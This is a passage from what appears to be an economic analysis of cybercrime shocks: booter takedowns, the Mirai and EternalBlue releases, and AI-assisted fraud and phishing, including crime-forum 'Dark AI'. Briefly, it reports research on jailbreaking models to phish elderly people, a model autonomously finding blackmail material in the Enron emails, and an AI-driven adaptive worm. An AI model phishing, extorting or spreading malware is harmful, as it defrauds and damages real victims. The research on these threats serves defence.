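| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
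| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A sentencing over the Mirai botnet, and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 booter addresses, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | about 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | no clear effect | |

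A 32% fall returns a market growing 68% a year to its size about nine months earlier, but this fall lasted only ten weeks. Some of the matches could be coincidences, since there were many police actions and court cases to choose from. Coincidence is less likely for Webstresser because the changes after its closure differed between countries. Attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe, while attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

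From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA also ran Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on Britain stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on the United States grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months later. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, so they look like the best value of all the measures, but the evidence is a single comparison between two countries. Vu and colleagues report mixed results from similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe.

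The 2022 operation shows how quickly suppliers can be replaced. The 49 addresses belonged to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours, but the returning sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits. The number of attacks recovered anyway. The two largest booters had survived, and new small ones made up the loss. The temporary fall may be partly due to Christmas, when attacks often decline. The eleven booters seized in May 2023 all returned, typically in about two days.

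These results suggest that booters were limited more by finding customers than by running servers. Closing the largest booter reduced attacks for three weeks, while closing the forum section where customers found and compared booters reduced them for 13 weeks. Taking payments was also a constraint. *Booting the Booters* cites earlier research which found that when PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to bitcoin. Bitcoin made large ransoms possible, but it was inconvenient for someone buying a $20 subscription.

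### The release of Mirai's source code

On 30 September 2016, one of the makers of Mirai, a program for hijacking internet-connected devices, published its source code on HackForums. He apparently feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Mirai took over cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords, and combined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one person's control. It infected almost 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours that August, and the botnet soon grew to between 200,000 and 300,000.

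Nine days before the release, the original botnet had attacked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues compare this with a previous public record of just over 300. That would be double the record, but they also note reports of attacks of 500 and 800 gigabits on unnamed victims. Whether Mirai brought a jump in attack size therefore depends on whether those reports are counted.

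Other criminals took about two weeks to adopt Mirai. By mid-October newer Mirai botnets had overtaken the original, judging by how often infected devices looked up their controllers' addresses. IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras* included the remark that "everyone is starting their own". On 21 October one of the new botnets attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and PayPal unreachable for many people. The attacker was probably targeting gaming services that used Dyn. By the end of February 2017 the researchers had found 33 separate groups of control servers, though they couldn't prove that each had a different owner.

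The number of hijacked devices did not grow with the number of operators, because their copies of Mirai competed for the same devices. Mirai removed rival programs from each device it infected, including other versions of itself. Operators also attacked each other, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control servers in the study. The total number of infected devices grew substantially only in late November, when somebody added a way into another type of home router. It briefly reached 600,000, then fell to about 100,000 by February as companies repaired routers and some networks apparently took action. In this report's terms, the market was saturated within weeks, and only access to new devices raised the limit.

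The number of attacks was also modest. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 in five months from all the Mirai botnets they could observe. vDOS alone had logged almost 170,000 in less than three months earlier that year. The difference in counting methods can't explain so large a gap. Mirai made very large attacks available to more people, but ordinary booters kept most of the everyday business.

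*Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) lists source code releases for similar botnets before Mirai, in 2008, 2012 and 2014, none of them nearly as famous. A free tool evidently doesn't guarantee a wave of attacks. Mirai spread quickly because it worked well with little modification and there were plenty of badly protected devices.

### Buying skill and automating upkeep

A chatbot that writes attack software would help a beginner very little here, because someone who wants to disconnect an opponent can already rent an attack for the price of a meal. The same reasoning applies to any crime for which people can hire skilled help cheaply.

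But the price of a service doesn't include the risk of dealing with its seller, who may be a scammer or a police officer. A criminal who gets the same help from a model on his own computer avoids that risk. This matters little for a $20 subscription, but it could matter much more when a job requires an expensive specialist and a newcomer lacks the reputation to persuade one to work with him.

AI that does the upkeep could make a larger difference. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* gives two reasons why booter owners hadn't automated their routine work: most of them lacked the skill, and legitimate companies kept closing the accounts they depended on. An AI agent could supply the skill, and it could watch the servers, answer customers and move the service to a new host at any hour without getting bored and leaving. Companies would still close accounts, but the owner would spend less time recovering.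 Crime forums have so far shown no real market for such automation.

For booters, cheaper upkeep would probably raise profits more than the number of attacks. Subscriptions are already cheap, and the quick recovery after December 2022 suggests enough people are willing to run the sites. Cheaper upkeep may affect botnets like Mirai more. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Griffioen used 7,500 decoy devices to study Mirai and its descendants and found that they would die out unless their operators kept starting new infections. An AI agent that did this continuously, and also looked for new kinds of device to infect, could keep a much larger botnet alive than a bored operator can. If several operators had such agents, though, they would soon be competing for the same devices again.

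## EternalBlue, a government exploit leaked in 2017

Mirai's source code gave criminals a fairly crude program that tried factory-set passwords. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue and kept it secret for several years before it became public, six and a half months after Mirai's code. Few criminals could have made anything like it, but the leak made it available to all of them on the same day. That makes the leak the closest precedent for a sudden public release of a very capable AI system.

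EternalBlue took advantage of a mistake in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) explains that an attacker who sent a specially built message to a computer with this flaw could run programs on it. The program the attacker chose to run, called the payload, might lock files, steal passwords or just use the processor. Because nobody had to type a password or open an attachment, the payload could also be a worm, a program that looks for other computers with the same flaw and copies itself to them.

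### From the patch to the outbreaks

In January 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which had been publishing stolen NSA tools since the previous summer, advertised a set that worked on Windows. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers put the tools online, along with a program for running them. Security researcher Matthew Hickey, quoted in Engadget's *'Shadow Brokers' dump of NSA tools includes new Windows exploits* (2017), warned that within about an hour any attacker could have a simple kit for breaking into Windows computers around the world.

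Microsoft replied in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that it had already patched the flaws behind nine of the twelve exploits it listed, and that the other three didn't work on versions of Windows it still supported. It had fixed four of the nine, including EternalBlue, only a month before the leak. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) suggested that someone had warned the company, and the Washington Post later reported that the NSA had. By the time EternalBlue leaked, it worked only on computers without the update.

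Criminals seeking profit were the first to use EternalBlue on a large scale. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* dates the start of their campaign to 2 May at the latest and possibly to 24 April, which is 10 to 18 days after the leak. Adylkuzz mines the cryptocurrency Monero, using the victim's computer to do calculations that earn new coins for the criminal. A version of it had existed since October 2014, so its operators only had to add a new way of spreading it. Each time Proofpoint's researchers put an unprotected computer online, Adylkuzz took it over within 20 minutes.

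WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware, followed on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. It demanded $300 in bitcoin, or $600 after three days, and reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The American and British governments later attributed it to North Korea.

NotPetya, which the same governments attributed to the Russian military, began on 27 June with a poisoned update to an accounting program popular in Ukraine. It then spread inside companies' networks using EternalBlue and passwords collected from infected computers. The passwords let it enter fully patched machines, so the leak doesn't account for all of the damage. NotPetya displayed a ransom note, but nobody could reverse the damage it did to disks.

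Other criminals experimented with the leaked code. Cisco Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, found it in two more programs, Uiwix and EternalRocks, within weeks. Gangs that robbed bank accounts were slower. According to Proofpoint's *Retefe banking Trojan leverages EternalBlue exploit in Swiss campaigns*, the makers of Retefe, which targeted customers of Swiss banks, added the exploit by 5 September, nearly five months after the leak. They copied most of it from a public demonstration and used it to spread from one infected office computer to others on the same network. They had removed it by 20 September, which they probably wouldn't have done if it had raised their income much.

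### Billions in damage, little income

| Attack | Who was responsible | Attackers' income | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | North Korea, according to the US and Britain | $86,000 to $140,000 | up to $4 billion |
| NotPetya | Russia, according to the US and Britain | about $10,000 | more than $10 billion |
| Adylkuzz | criminals | at least $43,000 by mid-May 2017 | no estimate |
| Smominru, another mining program | criminals | $2.8 million to $3.6 million by early 2018 | no estimate |

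Much of the difference between estimates of WannaCry's income comes from which payments they count and when they value the bitcoin. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) identified 238 ransom payments, worth about $86,000 when paid. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) counted nearly everything that reached the attackers' accounts and got $102,703. Bitcoin had risen by the time the attackers emptied the accounts in August 2017, and Meyer (2017), in *WannaCry Ransoms Suddenly Leave Attackers’ Bitcoin Wallets*, put the sum at around $140,000.

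By the highest damage estimate, WannaCry cost its victims about $40,000 for every dollar it earned. For NotPetya, whose damage figure comes from the White House, the ratio is about a million to one. Both damage figures are rough. Even in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), one of the best documented victims, nobody added up the cost at the time. No NHS organisation paid the ransom. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found disruption at at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, and an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. WannaCry had locked computers at only 34 of those trusts. The other 46 weren't counted as infected but still reported disruption, many because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution.

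Hardly anyone else paid either. The attackers received 238 payments from more than 200,000 infected computers, or about one per thousand. They had meant to give each victim a separate bitcoin address, but a programming error made WannaCry show every victim one of the same three. The attackers therefore couldn't tell who had paid, and SecurityWeek reported that victims who paid were unlikely to get their files back. The attackers soon released a corrected version, but most infections came from the faulty one.

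The worm also stopped early. Before locking any files, it tried to contact a web address and shut down if it got an answer. Its makers may have meant this to detect the test systems analysts use to study hostile programs. Nobody owned the address until the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered it on the evening of 12 May, which stopped most of the attack within a day of its start. Microsoft also issued an emergency patch for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, and organisations hurried to install the March update. Adylkuzz may have helped too, because it kept rivals out by closing the vulnerable connection on each computer it took over.

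The payment error probably cost the attackers more than the off switch and the patches did. If WannaCry had infected ten times as many computers and victims had paid at the same rate, it would have earned about $860,000. Locky, ransomware that criminals had been sending out in ordinary emails since early 2016, took at least $7.8 million. The SamSam gang, which attacked selected organisations and priced the ransom by the number of locked machines, had taken at least about $600,000 by mid-2017, and *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* cites another estimate of $1.9 million. A competent way of collecting money was worth more than an excellent way into computers, as we would expect from Lyne and MacColl's argument about bottlenecks.

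That bottleneck was partly a bug, though, and the attackers themselves managed to fix it. An AI system that writes and tests code would be well suited to catching such a mistake before release. If 5% of WannaCry's 200,000 victims had paid $300 each, the attackers would have collected $3 million, most of it within days. The low income of 2017 is therefore weak evidence about what a better-prepared gang could earn from a similar leak.

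### Mining, and how long the exploit stayed in use

Mining avoids the payment problem because the victim never has to agree to anything, which is probably why it became the most successful criminal use of EternalBlue. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* describes a network of more than 526,000 infected Windows computers, most of them apparently servers, which had mined about 8,900 Monero by early 2018. At that point the network was earning around $8,500 a day, or less than two cents per computer.

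Most of Smominru's dollar income came from a rise in Monero's price. Proofpoint's two reports imply a price of about $27 per coin in May 2017 and about $354 in early 2018. At the earlier price, the whole haul would have been worth about $240,000, and not all of that came from EternalBlue, because the operators also had other ways of breaking in. Mining was also a small criminal business compared with ransomware. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) estimated that mining malware had brought in nearly $58 million from 2007 to early 2019. Ransomware gangs took almost four times as much in 2019 alone.

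Smominru also shows roughly how long the exploit remained useful. BleepingComputer's *Smominru Botnet Infected Over 500,000 Windows Machines* explains that it is the same network as MyKings. At the end of 2019, more than two and a half years after the patch, Sophos found MyKings still using EternalBlue to spread within networks, but with only about 45,000 infected computers and an income of around $300 a day. Sophos attributed the lower income mainly to the fall in Monero's price, but the number of infected computers had also fallen by more than 90%, if the two companies' counts are comparable. WannaCry also kept turning up on neglected machines, and in August 2018 a variant halted production at several factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

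### A spike in harm without a lasting rise in crime

The NSA had possessed the exploit for years before 2017, so the leak spread an existing capability rather than creating a new one. Within a day, access went from the agency and the thieves who had stolen from it to anyone with an internet connection. Attackers began using the exploit two to four weeks later. Harm then rose by billions of dollars in less than three months and fell again, but criminal income hardly changed. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* traced at least $12.8 million in payments from victims between 2013 and mid-2017, and WannaCry and NotPetya together made up less than 1% of that minimum.

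A spike ends when its cause runs out, which here meant unpatched computers, while a lasting rise needs a repeatable business that funds its own next attacks. In the same study's plot of ransom payments over time, the lines for WannaCry and Locky shot up and then went flat, while SamSam's climbed at a nearly even pace for a year. SamSam was the better guide to the future, since ransomware gangs later made their fortunes from attacks carried out by hand on organisations, although an analyst watching the damage would have picked WannaCry as the turning point of 2017.

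EternalBlue may have contributed to that later growth in ways the payment records don't show. Trend Micro's *Retefe Banking Malware Starts Leveraging EternalBlue* notes that TrickBot and Emotet, two much larger banking malware programs, also improved their methods of spreading after the 2017 outbreaks. Ransomware gangs later commonly used both to get into companies. Nobody has separated the exploit's contribution from that of the programs' other features.

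### What carries over to the release of AI models

Criminals would probably adopt an AI tool just as quickly if it fit an existing business. Adylkuzz's operators needed less than three weeks because they already had a program, a currency and a way to profit. The NHS had sent out alerts about the patch in March and April 2017, yet most of its infected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and lacked only the update. Early access to an AI model that finds flaws would similarly give defenders more time, but that does little for organisations that don't use it. Nobody could take the leaked tools back once they were public, and the same is true of an open-weight model.

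EternalBlue, however, was a finished product that did the same thing on every vulnerable computer. Someone still has to turn a general AI model's output into a working attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers in real use (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*). A packaged attack tool such as ARTEX, which a later section covers, is closer to EternalBlue than a model alone is.

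The largest difference is that no patch can remove a general ability to find flaws like the one EternalBlue used, which a single patch closed. *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers* (Harper, 2026) describes an experimental worm that uses an open model, running on a single graphics processor, to adapt its attacks as it spreads. Closing one flaw would stop WannaCry, but a worm like this might then look for another.

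Defenders can still patch each flaw as it comes to light, which limits how long an exploit stays useful. The average number of working exploits equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by how long each stays useful. Suppose an exploit as good as EternalBlue is useful for six months. If one appears every five years, criminals have such a tool a tenth of the time, and each causes a separate spike. If AI produces one a month, they have about six at any moment, and the spikes merge into a lasting rise. Cutting the useful life to one month would reduce the number to about one. AI can help defenders patch faster, and it can also help them find flaws before criminals do.

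Even then, criminals would compete for the same computers, and their income would still depend on getting paid. These limits don't apply to damage. A gang that lives on ransoms has some reason to attack no more victims than it can deal with, but someone who wants to destroy, or who releases a worm carelessly, does not. The bottleneck argument therefore predicts what criminals will earn much better than what their victims, or the victims of hostile states, will lose.

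## Fraud with generated text, voices and faces

In most fraud the victim hands over the money, so the criminal's main task is persuasion, whereas the EternalBlue exploit broke into computers without any help from their users. Generative AI is well suited to persuasion without modification, because it writes fluently in many languages and can imitate a particular person's voice or face. This is probably why criminals have adopted AI more for fraud than for any other crime.

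Fraud also causes most of the losses that victims report. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from the American public, and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) attributes almost 85% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses to fraud. Ransomware accounts for only $32 million, though that figure mostly leaves out lost business and repairs.

### From written lures to a faked meeting

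Mass phishing used to be fairly easy to recognise. Thousands of people received the same email, so a filter that had identified one copy could block the rest. Readers also learned to distrust clumsy English. A language model can give every recipient a different, correctly written message at almost no extra cost. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, add that a model can keep up a conversation for days or weeks to gain the victim's trust.

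Voice-cloning software needs only a short recording of a person to read any text aloud in that person's voice. Criminals may have used it years before ChatGPT. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary after a call from someone who sounded like his boss in Germany. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, believed the caller had used AI. Families now get such calls too, in "distress" scams where the caller uses a cloned voice to beg a parent or grandparent for money after an invented accident or arrest. Americans reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025.

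Fake video can be recorded, as in an advertisement where a celebrity appears to recommend an investment, or live, as in a call where software replaces the caller's face. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the words, or a cough can be heard but not seen. Those applicants usually want access to the employer's network more than the salary.

The best-known theft by fake video happened in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. A finance employee received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected phishing. The sender then arranged a video conference, where the employee saw and heard what seemed to be the finance chief and several familiar colleagues, and stopped doubting the message.

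According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The thieves had apparently prepared the video in advance from public footage. They asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly, so they never had to simulate a real conversation. They gave further orders by message, email and one-to-one calls. The employee sent a total of HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud about a week later by asking head office.

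Most of this was ordinary business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. The thieves used AI to fake the boss's face, which got them past one check. They still needed bank accounts that could take millions of dollars, and a call to the finance chief's usual number would have stopped them.

Thefts on this scale have not become routine, at least not in a form that victims recognise. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025. Only 135 of them mentioned AI, and the losses in those cases came to $30 million, not much more than Arup lost in about a week.

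### Trials of AI-written phishing

In 2023, phishing emails designed by people still worked clearly better than those written by AI. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked the link in emails written by GPT, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people designed using a set of expert rules and 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails.

A year later, the gap between AI and human experts had closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and randomly divided them into four groups. They built a program for spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person. The program searched the web for each target, compiled a profile, and wrote and sent an email with no human help. Fifty-four percent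 of recipients clicked, the same share as for an email by human experts. The share rose only to 56% when a person corrected the AI's work, and was 12% for an ordinary phishing email.

With about 25 people in each group, one click moves the result by four percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI and the experts. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person using details of that person's work. All the participants had told the researchers their field and university, and expected targeted marketing.

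The 12% is also a low baseline. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, includes a 2017 test on 7,225 students, long before ChatGPT. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% clicked on a warning about course registration. AI's 54% is four and a half times the 12% for ordinary phishing but only about one and a half times the rate for that one well-chosen email, though the students in the two studies may have differed.

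*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) offers better evidence that AI matches human writers, from a much larger test at a university with roughly 9,000 employees. It compared phishing emails that seemed to come from inside the university, some written by AI and some by communications professionals. The AI's emails worked as well as the professionals' and sometimes better.

In the newest trial with click rates, from November 2025, Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked, and with so few clicks the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The emails came from templates and the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, so the fall from 54% doesn't mean that AI has become less persuasive. Nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so the trial shows that AI can deceive older people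 but not how much it would help a scammer.

Two studies asked people to judge emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group judged real phishing samples and another judged AI-written emails based on public social media posts. The AI-written emails seemed more realistic and less suspicious, and the more personal they were, the less suspicion they aroused. But people may behave differently with a full inbox than when they are asked to judge an email. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) also cautions that making messages easier to write doesn't make them all equally convincing, and that some workplace details can make a reader suspicious.

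AI seems to write about as well as a competent swindler, but the larger change is in cost. When Heiding and colleagues did the program's work by hand for four targets, they took an average of 23 minutes to research each person and 10 more to write the email. The program did both for about four cents.

### Why most people never met a targeted attack

An argument by Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains why saving half an hour per victim matters. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), he asked why so few internet users came to harm although most neglected basic precautions. He distinguished scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Sending ten million phishing emails, for example, costs hardly more than sending five million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of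 Targeted Attacks* noted at the time.

A targeted attacker has to earn as much from the same outlay as a scalable one to make the extra work worthwhile. If $1,000 buys either a million identical emails or ten carefully researched ones, each researched email must bring in 100,000 times as much on average. A higher success rate can supply part of that, but the rest has to come from richer victims, whom the attacker must be able to pick out in advance. Such victims are scarce. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%. The share is that low because a few very large fortunes raise the average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

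A simpler condition, weaker than Herley's, is that an attempt must at least pay for itself. If it succeeds with probability *p*, brings in loot *V* and costs *c*, it pays only when

*p* × *V* > *c*

so the smallest loot worth pursuing is *c*/*p*. Suppose that 2% of attempts succeed. At $100 per attempt, the attacker needs victims with at least $5,000 to steal. At $1 per attempt, $50 is enough. If the number of people with at least a given sum to steal is inversely proportional to that sum, 100 times as many people become worth attacking.

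People will also become warier. If only 0.5% of attempts succeed, the threshold at $1 per attempt is $200, and the gain is 25-fold. Wariness would cancel the gain entirely only if it cut the success rate to 0.02%, or one attempt in 5,000.

The cost model of Heiding and colleagues provides less arbitrary numbers for a rough version of this calculation. They assume that a successful phish brings in $136, that 2.35% of clicks lead to money, and that a phisher could otherwise earn the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. On those assumptions, a successful phish must bring in at least about $215 to be worthwhile if human experts write the emails, and about $11 if the emails are automated. The assumed $136 lies between the two, so targeted phishing loses money when done by hand and makes money when done with AI.

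That result depends heavily on the 2.35% rate, at which legitimate advertisers typically turn clicks into sales. At 0.6% and with American wages, even automated phishing loses money. The phisher also has to build the program, which the researchers estimate would cost about $16,000. At the Russian wage and the middle rate, the phisher would need to target around 10,000 people to earn that back. A seller of crime-as-a-service could spread this cost over many buyers.

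### When cheaper attempts bring a sudden rise

A falling cost doesn't by itself produce a jump. If the cost of an attempt halves every year, and the number of victims worth targeting is inversely proportional to that cost, the number doubles every year. It grows a hundredfold in less than seven years, but always at the same rate. If the cost instead fell from $100 to $1 in a single year, perhaps because one program replaced the last human step, the number would be more than five years ahead of that trend.

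Even if the cost of fraud falls smoothly, the number of people worth defrauding can jump if many have about the same amount to steal. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 10,000 have more than $5,000 that a thief could steal, and everyone else has between $400 and $600. An attempt costs $100 at first and succeeds 2% of the time, so on average a thief profits only by targeting people with more than $5,000. If the cost halves every year, that threshold falls to $2,500, $1,250 and then $625 over three years, and the same 10,000 people remain the only ones worth targeting. In the fourth year it falls to about $312, and all million people become worth targeting. Real savings vary far more than this, but a bank's daily limit on transfers could have a similar effect by making many customers equally valuable to a thief.

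Herley's comparison of mass and targeted attacks suggests another way a jump could happen. Say a criminal can turn $1,000 into $1,500 with mass emails, and that a targeted attempt brings in $60 on average (a 2% chance of $3,000). If each targeted attempt costs $50, the same $1,000 buys 20 attempts and returns $1,200, which is a profit but a smaller one than mass emails make. At $40 per attempt the two methods return the same amount, and at $25 the targeted attempts return $2,400. A small fall in cost from just above $40 to just below it would therefore give every such criminal a reason to switch to targeted attacks. The switch would probably be slower than this arithmetic suggests, because criminals take time to adopt new methods.

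The cost of collecting the money limits this effect. If each success costs a further *k* for bank accounts, helpers and long conversations, the threshold becomes *c*/*p* + *k*. With *k* at $500, cutting the cost of an attempt from $100 to $1 lowers the threshold from $5,500 to $550, which makes ten times as many people worth attacking, rather than 100 times as many. Even if emails were free, the threshold would still be $500. This is the bottleneck argument expressed in terms of cost. The profit estimates above don't account for it, because Heiding and colleagues left out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

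Carlini and colleagues apply similar economics to intrusion and extortion in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025). Attackers have concentrated on software with millions of users because finding a serious flaw took a lot of expert work. A language model could lower *c* by finding easy flaws in thousands of products with only a few thousand users each. Ransomware attackers have also made much the same threat to every victim. A model could raise *V* by reading the files on each computer and choosing the most damaging threat for its owner.

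Carlini and colleagues tried the second method on the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, a model found evidence that an executive was having an affair, which a blackmailer could have used. The emails have been public for two decades, so they may have been an easier test than a stranger's files. Finding a secret also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay to keep it hidden. The researchers thought some of their attacks were still too expensive for wide use in 2025, but expected cheaper models to change that.

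### What victims and police report

In its report for 2025, the FBI lists 22,364 complaints under the label "AI Related", 2.2% of the total, with losses of $893 million. It did not record this label in 2023 or 2024.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses ($ million) | AI-related ($ million) | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 30 | 1.0% |
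| Technical support scams | 2,135 | 19 | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 929 | 19 | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | 363 | 13 | 3.5% |
| All complaints | 20,877 | 893 | 4.3% |

These figures depend on what victims noticed and chose to report. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved, so the AI-related figures may be too low. They may also include frauds that only advertised AI, such as the fake AI trading platforms in INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026). The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, but much of that difference arises because investment fraud, which causes large losses, makes up a larger share of AI-related complaints. Within investment fraud the averages are closer, at about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $119,000 for all complaints.

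Because AI-related losses have been labeled for only one year, total losses are a better place to look for a jump. They grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year. From 2022 to 2025, when generative AI became widely available, they grew by about 27% a year. The 26% rise in 2025 was close to that average. Even if none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of that rise.

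Losses among people aged 60 and over grew much faster, by 59% in 2025, to $7.7 billion. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, says $352 million of this was labelled as AI-related. Those AI-related losses would explain at most about an eighth of the increase.

Cheap labour may be one reason AI has had no clearer effect. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of these scams to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. A gang that pays its workers almost nothing saves little by replacing them with AI, but AI can still make them more productive. The Reuters journalists who worked with Heiding and Lermen found captives whom the gangs forced to use language models on their targets.

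INTERPOL (2026) gave a far higher estimate in August 2026, announcing that AI was enabling 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa. The 55% is most likely the share of surveyed countries whose police said they saw AI in cybercrime cases at least occasionally. The underlying report adds together 47% "occasionally" and 8% "frequently", which can't be shares of crimes because a single crime can't use AI occasionally. They fit shares of the 36 countries that answered INTERPOL's survey, since 17 countries are 47% of 36 and three are 8%. A country where AI appeared in one case in a hundred could have answered "occasionally", so the 55% is compatible with a share of crimes as low as the FBI's 2.2%.

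The same report shows a jump in reported harm in Africa, but a single network may account for all of it. Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and identified victims from 35,000 to 87,000. INTERPOL attributes the rise mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated deception. The average loss stayed at about $5,500, so the increase came entirely from more victims, as one would expect if AI had made attempts cheaper. But INTERPOL also describes a 2025 police operation against one network based in Zambia, with 60,000 victims and $300 million in losses. If the 2025 totals include that network, losses and victims in all other cases fell.

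## What users of crime forums do with AI

Victims and police usually see only the end of a fraud and often can't tell whether AI was involved. Criminals know what tools they used, and many discuss their work on internet forums. Hughes and colleagues studied these discussions in CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts spanning more than 15 years. Its forums cover general hacking and narrower trades such as stolen accounts, video-game cheating and romance scams.

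The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. That left 97,895 threads, some of which had nothing to do with AI. They used a language model to pick out 2,603 threads that seemed to be about programming with AI, then read those and 600 others drawn at random, half of them spread across topics. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

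In the random threads, programming was far less common than other uses of AI. The language model had mostly selected long conversations about programming, so someone who read only those would have thought programming was the main criminal use.

An update extends the data to 10 July 2026 and the total to 175,290 threads. The researchers read 575 threads from this period, 548 of them picked by the language model, so their findings for 2026 probably lean towards programming. The totals also imply about 11,000 new matching threads a month in 2026, up from about 2,600 a month before. But the centre may have added forums or older threads, which would also raise the total, so this apparent fourfold rise is weak evidence of a jump in talk about AI.

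### A gang in a box, or the same trade with better tools

Hughes and colleagues compare what they read with two scenarios of their own. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a whole gang's work is packaged as software, while in "Vibercrime" the existing business continues with better tools. People would still have to keep the packaged AI agents running, because police, technology companies and rival criminals would keep interfering. Owners of these packages would also compete for the same infected computers, web hosting and payment services, so even this extreme scenario could soon reach saturation.

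"Vibercrime" takes its name from vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary words and letting AI write it. In this scenario, skilled criminals work somewhat faster, though checking the AI's code uses up some of the time saved. One programmer can look after more projects, so a criminal business needs fewer staff. Beginners enter the trade and sell fragile programs they don't understand.

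Hughes and colleagues found almost no forum posts offering agents that run a crime with little supervision, and almost no reports from buyers who had earned money with them. We would expect to see both if the Stand-Alone Complex were arriving. Most of what they read was closer to Vibercrime, except that beginners gained less than even that scenario assumes.

### WormGPT and other "Dark AI"

From 2023, sellers on the major forums advertised chatbots supposedly made for crime, which Hughes and colleagues call Dark AI. The best known was WormGPT. Advertisements usually promised a model with no guardrails, often with extra training on hacking material. News reports and security companies' marketing made these products famous, but forum users mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Those who had tried one often complained that it couldn't produce working code without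 a lot of expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used these products to learn hacking or build a working tool.

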